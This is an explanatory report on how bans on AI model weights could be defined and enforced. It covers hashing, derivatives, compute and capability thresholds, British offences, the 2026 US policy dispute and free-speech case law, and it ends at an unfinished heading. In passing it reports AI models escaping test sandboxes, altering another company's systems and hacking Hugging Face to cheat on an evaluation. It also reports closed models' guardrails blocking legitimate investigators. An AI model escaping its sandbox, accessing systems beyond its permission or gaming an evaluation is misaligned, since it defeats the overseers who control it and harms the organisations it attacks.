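# Scanning, hash-matching and takedown regimes for prohibited AI model weights

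## What would a ban on model weights require?

A ban on model weights would be a law or treaty that forbids people from sharing, possessing or running particular AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. When someone types a question, a computer converts the text into numbers and passes them through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The weights are the multipliers, so changing them changes how the model behaves. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, stored in one or more ordinary files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

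Most people use AI models without ever handling the weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the output, so a government can easily restrict one of these models with an order to the company that runs it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

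An open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, has no such switch. Its developer usually publishes the files on a model hub, a website where people publish and download models, such as Hugging Face, ModelScope or Civitai. Each download is a complete working copy, bit-for-bit identical to the original. Whoever downloads it can run it offline, keep it on a drive or upload it somewhere else. The developer can take down the original page, but that doesn't remove the copies.

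### How weights change after release

The copies also change, because the freedom to alter an open-weight model is one of the main reasons people want one. *Fine-tuning* is further training that adjusts a model's existing weights. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of policy on open-weight models, points out that the same procedure can remove the refusals that a developer trained into the model. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the files to about a quarter of their size and changes the stored values throughout. *Pruning* deletes weights, or whole parts of a model, to make it smaller. An *adapter* is a small separate file of changes that a user applies to an unaltered base model, so the behaviour that worries a regulator may depend on two files from two different people.

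A model made by altering another model's weights is a derivative of it. *Distillation* produces a different kind of model, which a developer trains on another model's outputs, copying its abilities but not its weights. The new model may do much of what the old one did and still have nothing in common with it as a file.

A ban would be harder to enforce because altered models are difficult to trace, as both sides of the American argument over open weights acknowledge. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by companies that defend such models, concedes that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Four months later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second congressional committee criticised the spread of Chinese models in a joint report. Their chairmen wrote that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and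 passed into other products" with no sign of where it came from.

### What an enforcer would have to do

Enforcing a ban on model weights involves four tasks: defining the prohibited model, recognising copies of it, removing them from the services that host them, and finding the copies and use that remain in private. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asked what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on all four tasks, and failure at an early one undermines those that follow, because a hub cannot remove a file it cannot recognise.

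A ban needs a definition that lets developers, model hubs and individual users determine in advance whether it covers a given file. Current proposals variously identify prohibited models by the developer's nationality, a failed safety test or the model's intended purpose. Each proposal must also specify which derivatives the ban covers, and whether it includes a distilled model that contains none of the original weights. Legislators have no settled standard to adopt. *Beyond the Binary* compared developers and governments across the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted rule for when or how to release an advanced model openly.

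Recognizing prohibited weights is a technical problem. A file's name is no guide because anyone can change it, and the numbers inside may have changed too. A test that requires too close a match will miss derivatives, while one that is too loose will flag lawful models, and each false positive means somebody loses their work. Removing the weights is mostly a legal problem, because it depends on which hubs and cloud companies a government can reach and what it can make them do.

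That leaves the copies on laptops, company servers and rented storage, which normally only the owner looks at. A state could search those places, or it could monitor machines instead of looking for files. It would do this through chip-use verification, a family of methods for learning what kind of work AI chips are doing. A draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, relies heavily on oversight of chips.

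No government would need to do all of this for every kind of ban, because "ban" covers at least four prohibitions that require very different powers.

A ban on *publishing* model weights applies to developers. Few organisations can build a frontier model, and those that can have offices and bank accounts, so a government can make release conditional on a licence or a test, much as it does with medicines. This doesn't require scanning files. It also doesn't affect weights that have already been released, or developers in countries without such a rule.

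A ban on *hosting* applies to model hubs and cloud providers. Lawmakers would have to require hosts to remove prohibited models, and someone would have to tell the hosts what to look for. An essay in Lawfare mentions liability for companies that host Chinese models among the ideas being considered. A ban on *business use* works through contracts, audits and paperwork, because companies keep records and have a lot to lose, but it affects only people who expect to be audited.

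A ban on *private possession* is the hardest to enforce. It needs either ordinary police work, with a suspect and a warrant, or a duty on device makers and storage companies to scan what their customers keep. The United Kingdom has written a possession offence for one narrow class, image generators made to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Nobody in the American dispute of 2026 was asking for a general ban on possession. Much of the confusion in that dispute comes from people using "ban" for different items on this list.

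### The American dispute of 2026

By June, a US interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. One independent index of model quality ranked it third in the world and another second, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). It was much cheaper to use than its American rivals.

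Officials reacted within days. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) summarised a 20 July report that the administration was weighing Entity List designations, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings, all of which would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covert large-scale distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were an option. Uren doubted that distillation explained Kimi K3's quality and cited Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who shared that doubt.

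The industry letter followed on 24 July. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed it initially, and Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. The signatories argued that open weights let small companies build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, prevent customers from being locked in to one supplier, and allow outside researchers to look for flaws. They acknowledged the risks, writing that a developer no longer controls weights once it releases them. But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, and that defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. On distillation, they wanted targeted legal action against unlawful extraction and opposed sweeping restrictions on the technique.

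Anthropic did not sign. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of presenting its commercial interest as concern for safety, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

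Amodei separates two fears. One is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that an army trains in secret. The other fear is that criminals and terrorists will misuse models, or that models will pursue aims their makers did not intend. Here Amodei thought open weights could be riskier than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. But a prohibition on American companies would not reach the people likely to misuse models, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for every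 sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The testing would have to be global and include China.

The post does not settle what should happen to a model that fails such a test, especially one already on a hub. A testing rule with no consequence for failure would be strange, so Amodei's position seems to lead to some power to stop a particular model, even though he rejects a ban on the category.

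For the moment the administration moved away from restricting open models. In early August it showed AI companies a voluntary plan for reviewing advanced models before release, which exempted open ones, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star reported in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). As of 15 October, the government had imposed neither a blanket ban nor new Entity List designations over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. A 15 November rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted remote access to advanced American chips through data centres in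 third countries, but it does not cover published weights (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

The House report came out on 20 November. Its chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They said the comparison understates the difficulty. An engineer can find a radio on a tower and unbolt it, but a renamed derivative of a model inside another company's product is far harder to trace. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists among the report's 12 recommendations a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, a standard for establishing where a model came from,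 and an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the AI components in a product. These measures apply to businesses that hold contracts and answer questionnaires, and a government could carry them out without searching anyone's private storage.

Blacklisting a developer is a weak way to restrict its model weights. American companies have kept using models from the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, even though it is on the Entity List. In July, though, both sides treated blacklisting as close to a ban, and ChinaTechNews described it as a step that would effectively block American access.

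### Is imperfect enforcement worth having?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made the fullest case for outlawing particular models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he called a ban on all open models "a terrible idea" but saw no reason to exempt them from safety tests. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had escaped a test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy thought it absurd that publication should exempt that version from the same scrutiny.

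Critics often object that testing an open model proves little, because a user can remove its safeguards afterwards, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy answered that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is true, but a company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse and cut off the customer, while the publisher of an open one can do neither. A better reply would be that testers can remove the safeguards first and judge the model by what it can do without them.

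MacCarthy argued that reviews are effective only if the law forbids the models that fail them, so "some method must be found" to restrict access to dangerous open weights. The usual objection is that no such method exists. MacCarthy quoted the journalist Tony Peng, who wrote that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the files. MacCarthy replied that people make the same argument about guns, yet governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography without considering the laws pointless because some people break them. In MacCarthy's view, anyone who wants a prohibited model must get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law reaches those companies. Any remaining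 copies would move to the dark web, where ordinary users would neither see them nor look for them.

Amodei's objection and MacCarthy's proposal conflict less than they seem to. Amodei was writing about a rule that forbids American businesses to *use* Chinese models, and it is hard to see how such a rule would slow down a terrorist. MacCarthy wanted to cut off supply, which would inconvenience lawful and unlawful users alike. Peng's objection does apply to cutting off supply, and MacCarthy's answer to it is only partly convincing. It works for someone who looks for a model after the ban and has no powerful computer, but not for someone who downloaded the weights on the first day or who owns the hardware to run them. How much the ban achieves depends on how many would-be attackers are in each group, which MacCarthy did not estimate.

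MacCarthy conceded that some hosts and users would be beyond the reach of American law, and proposed to solve this by agreement with China, since the two countries already cooperate against child pornography networks and scam centres. China may have its own reasons to agree. Uren cited reports that Beijing was considering export limits on open-weight models, and thought the Chinese government was unlikely to be comfortable for long with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

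The harm to defenders is harder to dismiss because there is a documented case. In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but this meant submitting real attack commands, which the models' guardrails blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own hardware. Agents built on the model worked through a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face reported that they did in hours what would usually take days, and that no sensitive data left its systems. Uren took this as a reason not to ban foreign open-weight models outright. The episode also shows that a determined organisation can run a capable model without renting cloud computing, which counts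 against MacCarthy's account of where the chokepoints are.

Attackers have the same tools. The House chairmen described a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the intruder used a penetration-testing program that ran on a DeepSeek model. The chairmen also noted that a newer Zhipu model could build complete cyber exploits unaided, and that stripping its safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. One of their main examples of danger is therefore the developer whose model helped Hugging Face.

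The industry letter rests on the assumption that broad access favours the defence. Amodei doubted that this holds everywhere. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and treatments take years even when everything goes well. If that is right, how much a ban would hurt lawful users depends heavily on which ability makes a model prohibited. A ban based on hacking skill would take a working tool away from people like the investigators at Hugging Face, unless the law exempts them. Lawful users would probably lose much less if models were banned for their skill with pathogens, though the authorities would still have to find the same kind of file in the same places.

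## How can a law define a prohibited model?

A law can define a prohibited model in at least five ways. It can list particular files, cover every model derived from a named one, limit the computing used in training, ban models that score above a threshold on a test of dangerous abilities, or ban models made for a forbidden purpose. The choice of definition determines which altered versions stay legal, and people who agree about which model is dangerous may still disagree about which definition to use.

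Suppose a company publishes a general-purpose model called Heron, with 100 billion weights. Government testers find that it gives a novice serious help in making a pathogen, and the government bans it. By then four other models are in circulation. The first is a 4-bit copy of Heron, which takes up about 50 gigabytes instead of 200. The second is a version of Heron that a drug company fine-tuned on its own research documents. The third is a small model, with 8 billion weights, that a start-up trained on text generated by Heron. The fourth is a model of similar ability to Heron that a foreign rival trained from scratch without using Heron.

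| Definition | Heron | 4-bit copy | Fine-tune | Small distilled model | Similar model from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed file | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Descent from Heron | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if distillation counts as descent | No |
| More than 10²⁴ operations in training | Yes | Only if a copy inherits Heron's total | Only if it inherits Heron's total | No | Not if the rival trained efficiently |
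| Tested capability | Yes | Probably | Depends on a new test | Only if the ability survived | Yes, once someone tests it |
| Made for a forbidden purpose | No | No | No | No | No |

### Listed files and their descendants

A list of files is the easiest definition to obey. The authority publishes a cryptographic hash of each prohibited file, a short code that changes completely if any bit of the file changes. Anyone can compute the hash of a file on their own drive and check it against the list, and a lawful file will almost never match by accident. But the list covers only exact copies. Quantization and fine-tuning change the files, so the versions that people run might all be legal.

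A law that prohibits models by name does not settle whether modified copies of an open-weight model are covered, although a list of names looks broader than a list of file hashes. If the law names Heron, for example, it is unclear whether a 4-bit quantized copy is still Heron. Names were enough for the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic because the company ran both models itself.

A descent rule covers every model made by altering Heron's weights, whatever the alteration or new name. Merged models are harder to classify. People often combine models by averaging their weights, and a merge that is 5% Heron and 95% a lawful model descends from both. A strict rule would ban it. A rule with a minimum share would be more lenient, but a model's share of the weights is a poor guide to which of its abilities survive the merge.

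A ban based on descent can also cover too much. The drug company's fine-tune would stay illegal even if a new test showed that it no longer had the dangerous ability. Descent is also hard to prove from similar weights, because the similarity doesn't show which model came from which. If Heron had begun as a fine-tune of a lawful model, its weights would look much like those of its parent and the parent's other descendants. An enforcer could show that one of these models was related to Heron and still not know whether the ban covered it.

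An ordinary descent rule does not cover distillation, which copies no weights. A legislature could extend the rule, but the dispute over Kimi K3 suggests the extended rule would be hard to apply. The White House alleged that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable. To prove this in court, a government would have to show that Moonshot collected Fable's answers and then trained Kimi K3 on them. Anthropic's server logs could help show the collection, if investigators could tie the accounts to Moonshot. The best evidence of the training would be Moonshot's own records, which are in China. Resemblance between the models is weak evidence, because developers train on much of the same internet text, which now includes a good deal written by Claude models. It is also unclear how much Fable's answers contributed to Kimi K3, which Uren and Ball questioned.

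Anthropic had logs of the questions put to its model. If the teacher is an open-weight model like Heron, the start-up can run it on its own machines, so nobody else has a record of the questions.

Wording such a rule is no easier than proving that a model violates it. A ban on every model trained on Heron's output would cover developers who had scraped web pages without knowing that Heron wrote them. A ban on models "substantially" trained on it would spare those developers, but there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model's ability came from one source. It is simpler to punish the act of extraction, as the industry letter and Amodei both proposed. That could lead to penalties for a company without making its weights illegal to download.

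### Training compute

A compute definition is based on the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Each token requires about two operations per weight to pass through the model, and about four more when the training program works backwards to adjust the weights. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, in which case N includes only the weights used. If Heron's developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the total is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

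*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on limits of this kind. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of older models. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. By their estimates, two open-weight models already exceeded the main limit, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. But the main limit applies to new training, and the plan is meant to leave current AI in use, so it defines a prohibited training run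 more than a prohibited file.

A training-compute threshold suits an inspector at a data centre, who can stop a run before the model exists, but it doesn't suit a model hub. A moderator who receives an unlabelled upload can get the number of weights from the file but not the number of training tokens, so they can't calculate the compute used.

A fixed limit also becomes outdated, as Scher and colleagues acknowledged, because better algorithms and data make models more capable for the same amount of compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, training a model as good as Heron would take fewer than 10²⁴ operations within two years, and the foreign rival could do it legally. A legislature could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would cover more small models that nobody is worried about.

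For derivatives, a law must also specify whose compute to count. The European Union has addressed this question for another purpose, which is deciding who must document a general-purpose model and meet the AI Act's other duties for "providers". Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the drug company fine-tuned Heron on 100 million tokens, it used about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 33,000 times less.

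This is reasonable for dividing up paperwork, since the drug company did very little to Heron, but it would be nearly useless for detecting dangerous changes. Stripping a model's safeguards also takes so little compute that it would fall far below the European threshold and probably below the 10²³ limit in the draft treaty. A ban would have to add the parent's compute to each derivative's total, which would turn the compute rule into a rule about descent. Even this rule wouldn't cover the start-up's distilled model. Training 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²² operations, and even if the law also counted the compute used to generate those tokens with Heron, the total would be around a quarter of the 10²⁴ limit.

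The United States briefly used a compute threshold to control exports of model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a classification called ECCN 4E091, which required a licence for many exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, however large the model, because the department wanted to stop secret American weights from leaving the country. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, so there is almost no experience of enforcing this definition.

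### Tested capability

A definition based on a capability test most closely matches the reason for a ban. If the worry is help with pathogens, the law can prohibit any model that gives more than a stated amount of help, no matter who trained it or how. Of the five definitions, only this one could cover both the start-up's distilled model and the foreign rival's model without tracing their origins. It could also clear the drug company's fine-tune if a new test showed that the model stayed within the limit.

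But a score depends on the tester as well as the model. The same weights do better with well-chosen instructions, access to software tools, or more time to work on an answer. Each result is therefore a minimum, because someone more skilful may later get more out of the model. Testing with the safeguards removed helps, but testers must then decide how much further training to try. With enough money, a tester could teach dangerous skills to a model that began with few of them, and the result would then depend more on the tester's budget than on the model. A law could fix the budget, for example by banning models that could be made to show dangerous skills for less than $10,000. Legislators would have to choose the figure, which would greatly affect which models were banned.

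A capability rule also gives users little warning, because someone who downloads a model can't tell from the file whether it would fail the test. Running the test takes expertise, and the authority would probably keep some questions secret because they could be hazardous themselves and developers might train on them. A developer can manage this by submitting a model before release, but the rule would be unfair to someone accused of possession unless the authority had published the model's result.

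Derivatives would multiply the testing required. A 4-bit copy usually performs slightly worse than the original, so if Heron failed narrowly, its copy might pass. Adding an adapter to a base model that passed can make the combination fail. No agency could test every variant of a popular model, so the law would need a presumption that a descendant of a failed model also fails until somebody shows otherwise. The drug company would have to pay for that proof.

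### Purpose, and the British offence

Britain has enacted a purpose-based ban that covers AI models. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt "a thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The definition of "thing" includes programs, services and "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover a set of weights or a small adapter. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Part 5 of the Act contains parallel offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland, but the Scottish offence leaves out drawn and other non-photographic images, which the English one covers.

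AI-generated abuse images were already illegal in Britain, but the models offenders had adapted to produce them were not, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Offenders train ordinary image models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, and some sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks this material, found a web page with links to models featuring 128 named victims.

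A purpose test works well for altered copies in a case like this. Quantizing or renaming such a model doesn't change what its maker built it for, and a person who merges it with another model for the same purpose has made or adapted a new prohibited model. The test also covers a model distilled from it or trained from scratch for the same use. The prosecution must prove the model's purpose, but not that it was derived from another model. The weights alone don't show purpose, though the training pictures, the file's description, an advertisement or a buyer's messages may make it obvious.

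Two defences cover people who have the file innocently, and the accused must prove them. Someone charged with possession has a defence if they didn't request the file and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone charged with possession or supply has a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the file was. The second defence matters especially for weights, because a person may download a merged model without knowing that it contains an abuse-image adapter. Neither defence is available to someone charged with making or adapting the generator.

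Anyone, not only a police officer, also has a defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world. The intelligence agencies have a defence when carrying out their functions, as do staff of the communications regulator Ofcom and people who assist it with online safety.

An internet company's protection depends on what it does. A network that only carries the file commits no offence, and temporary copies made to speed up delivery are exempt under certain conditions. A company that stores files for users, as a model hub does, is protected if it didn't know what the file was when the user uploaded it and removed it promptly on finding out. Section 72 does not itself require the company to check files, so a hub that runs no checks and receives no complaint can host a prohibited model without committing this offence.

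The factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", because it targets people who optimise models for abuse images. The statute does not exempt developers as such, so their protection depends on the words "made or adapted for use". On the natural reading, a company that publishes a general image model, knowing that some people will misuse it, has not made it for that use. A court may have to decide how far that protection extends, for instance where a company carelessly trained its model on data that included abuse images.

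The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and only some provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces. The official text still marked section 72 as not in force on 25 August, so nobody could have been prosecuted under it by then. Ministers made a fourth set of commencement regulations in October, so the section's status may have changed.

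The Act's other offence for image generators came into force on 29 June. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* applies to tools for making fake intimate images of people, often called nudification tools. Ministers added the offence partly in response to an amendment from Baroness Bertin, as Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*. It covers making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply a generator, but not possessing one, and the maximum sentence is three years in prison. The test of a tool's purpose is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was for making such images. The Home Office published guidance for police in October, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

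A defendant has a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool from making such images without the subject's consent. This test is easier to apply to a website operator, who can block requests and close accounts, than to the publisher of an open-weight model, who has to take those steps before release. The Act gives no guidance on how much is enough. Publishers of most general image models would probably not need this defence, since a reasonable person wouldn't regard those models as nudification tools.

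The abuse-image offence punishes possession but protects people who had no reason to suspect what they had. The intimate-image offence uses a looser test of purpose but does not punish mere possession. If Parliament had combined the looser test with a possession offence, many owners of ordinary image software might have had reason to worry.

A person who tests whether a model can produce abuse images may end up producing some. Peers heard in a Lords debate that testers could be prosecuted for this (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Section 111 now lets ministers make regulations that create defences for testers they authorise. These testers could include AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Ministers can also charge fees, impose conditions and make it a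 crime to break them. Parliament must first approve the regulations in draft (*Delegated powers memorandum*, 2025). Ministers have had this power since 29 June, but testers are protected only once ministers have used it.

The power extends to the abuse-image generator offence but not to the intimate-image one. This makes little difference to someone who only tries out a nudification tool, since using a tool isn't making or supplying it. It could matter to a researcher who fine-tunes an image model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, because fine-tuning is arguably adapting the model. The researcher would have to rely on the general defence for preventing crime, or wait for ministers to add the offence to the list, which they can do by regulation. A capability-based ban on models like Heron would need similar permissions, because testers would have to possess prohibited models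 and sometimes make them more dangerous.

### Can the British wording cover general-purpose models?

Section 72 works as a definition because abuse-image generators have no ordinary lawful use and offenders build them specifically to make such images. Heron's developer, by contrast, wanted a good general-purpose model. If Parliament copied section 72 and replaced abuse images with pathogens, the offence would cover none of the five models in the example. It would cover a fine-tune trained specifically for weapons work, but an attacker who could get enough help from Heron wouldn't need one.

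Legislators could base the prohibition on the user's purpose instead of the maker's. Britain does this for hacking tools. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to supply a program or data for use in computer crime, or to obtain it intending to use it that way. Weights are data, so the offence could apply to a model. Under such a rule, Hugging Face's investigators could lawfully run GLM 5.2, while an intruder who obtained the same file for a break-in would commit a crime. This is fair to defenders, but model hubs would have no prohibited files to scan for.

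A ban on particular general-purpose models would probably need to combine several definitions. The authority could use a capability test to decide which models to ban and name them in a public list, and a descent rule could extend each entry to altered copies. People who unknowingly held a renamed copy would need a defence like the one in section 72. On the day the authority listed Heron, the 4-bit copy and the drug company's fine-tune would also become illegal, and the company could apply for an exemption if a new test cleared its version. The distilled model and the foreign rival's model would stay legal until the authority found and tested each one.

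## Would such a ban survive a free-speech challenge?

In the United States, a ban on publishing dangerous model weights has a fair chance of surviving a free-speech challenge if legislators draft it carefully. A ban on keeping them at home is less likely to survive. Appeals courts have ruled on encryption software, a DVD-unlocking program and files for 3D-printed guns, but apparently not yet on weights, so any prediction relies on analogy to cases like these.

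A judge would first decide whether the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", covers weights. If it doesn't, the government needs only a rational reason for the ban. If it does, the judge must choose between two stricter standards. *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to laws that restrict speech for reasons unrelated to its content. The government must show that the law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. *Strict scrutiny* applies to laws that target speech because of its content. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail this test.

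### What courts have decided about code

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to publish strong encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program's source code, the text that programmers write and read. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that encryption source code is expressive as cryptographers use it, and that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before publication. The panel expressed no opinion on object code, the version a computer runs, because it had no evidence that people used it to express anything. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The dispute ended without a new ruling, so the opinion binds no court, although judges still cite it.

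*Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Judges consider what the code can do only later, when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back for intermediate scrutiny and never decided whether the encryption export rules at issue were valid.

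The Second Circuit went further in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges treated both source code and object code as speech when one programmer communicates with another. Corley still lost, because the judges held that Congress had banned such programs for their ability to unlock DVDs rather than for the information they convey to programmers, and that the ban passed intermediate scrutiny. Someone who publishes weights could likewise persuade a court that the weights are speech and still lose.

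Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, has been in litigation over them for more than a decade. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld a trial judge's refusal to suspend federal export controls on the files, without deciding whether they were speech. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who isn't a registered or licensed manufacturer. The company sued, and on 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of its case.

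In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment can cover code but not "purely functional code". To tell the difference, a judge must look at the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it conveys, if anything. Defense Distributed's complaint gave too little detail to apply this test, so the Third Circuit did not decide whether gun files are speech, or whether New Jersey's law would be valid if they are.

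The test binds federal trial courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. A federal judge in Florida adopted it two weeks later (Blackman and Flores, 2026). Blackman and Flores, the company's lawyers, have asked the Supreme Court to review the case. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* argues that the Third Circuit contradicted *Junger* by considering what code does before deciding whether the First Amendment applies. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) showed no decision by 2 December.

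### Are weights speech or machinery?

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, makes the best case that weights are machinery. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody reads billions of numbers to find out what a developer thinks. Even experts have to run the model or analyse it with software. They can learn something about a model from its weights, but people can learn about any object by studying it. Rozenshtein borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also conclude that sharing weights is conduct.

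In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), Michel Paradis argues the opposite for language models. On this view, weights are data, and the separate program that runs the model supplies the instructions. The data represent a body of writing that the developer selected, and the Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech can be expressive. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Weights would be protected even though people can't read them directly, just as the First Amendment protects digital photographs, which are also lists of numbers until software decodes them.

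The photograph answers the point about readability well, but it is a weaker comparison in other ways. Decoding a photograph gives back the picture the photographer took, whereas a model produces sentences its developer never saw or chose. Krause's opinion also makes the argument from data harder to defend. Krause rejects the idea that all information is speech and compares code to aeronautical charts, which convey information but have been treated by courts as products.

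Rozenshtein's argument has a weak point too, because a language model's function is to produce language. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Courts have not settled this. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal trial judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. If output is protected, a ban on weights could violate users' rights, just as a ban on selling a video game would, even though nobody reads the game's object code. Rozenshtein accepts this but points out that most people use models on a company's servers and don't need the weights. Access through those servers is little help to users whose work the hosted models refuse, such as Hugging Face's investigators.

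Rozenshtein has the better argument about an ordinary release on a model hub, where most people download weights to run them. The case would be different if a researcher published altered weights with a paper so that colleagues could study how a flaw arises inside the model. Under the Third Circuit's test, a court could treat the file as speech when it is shared for that purpose, but as a functional tool when it is released for people to run. A publisher would therefore need evidence of who studies the weights, how, and what they learn.

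### Licences, bans and prior restraint

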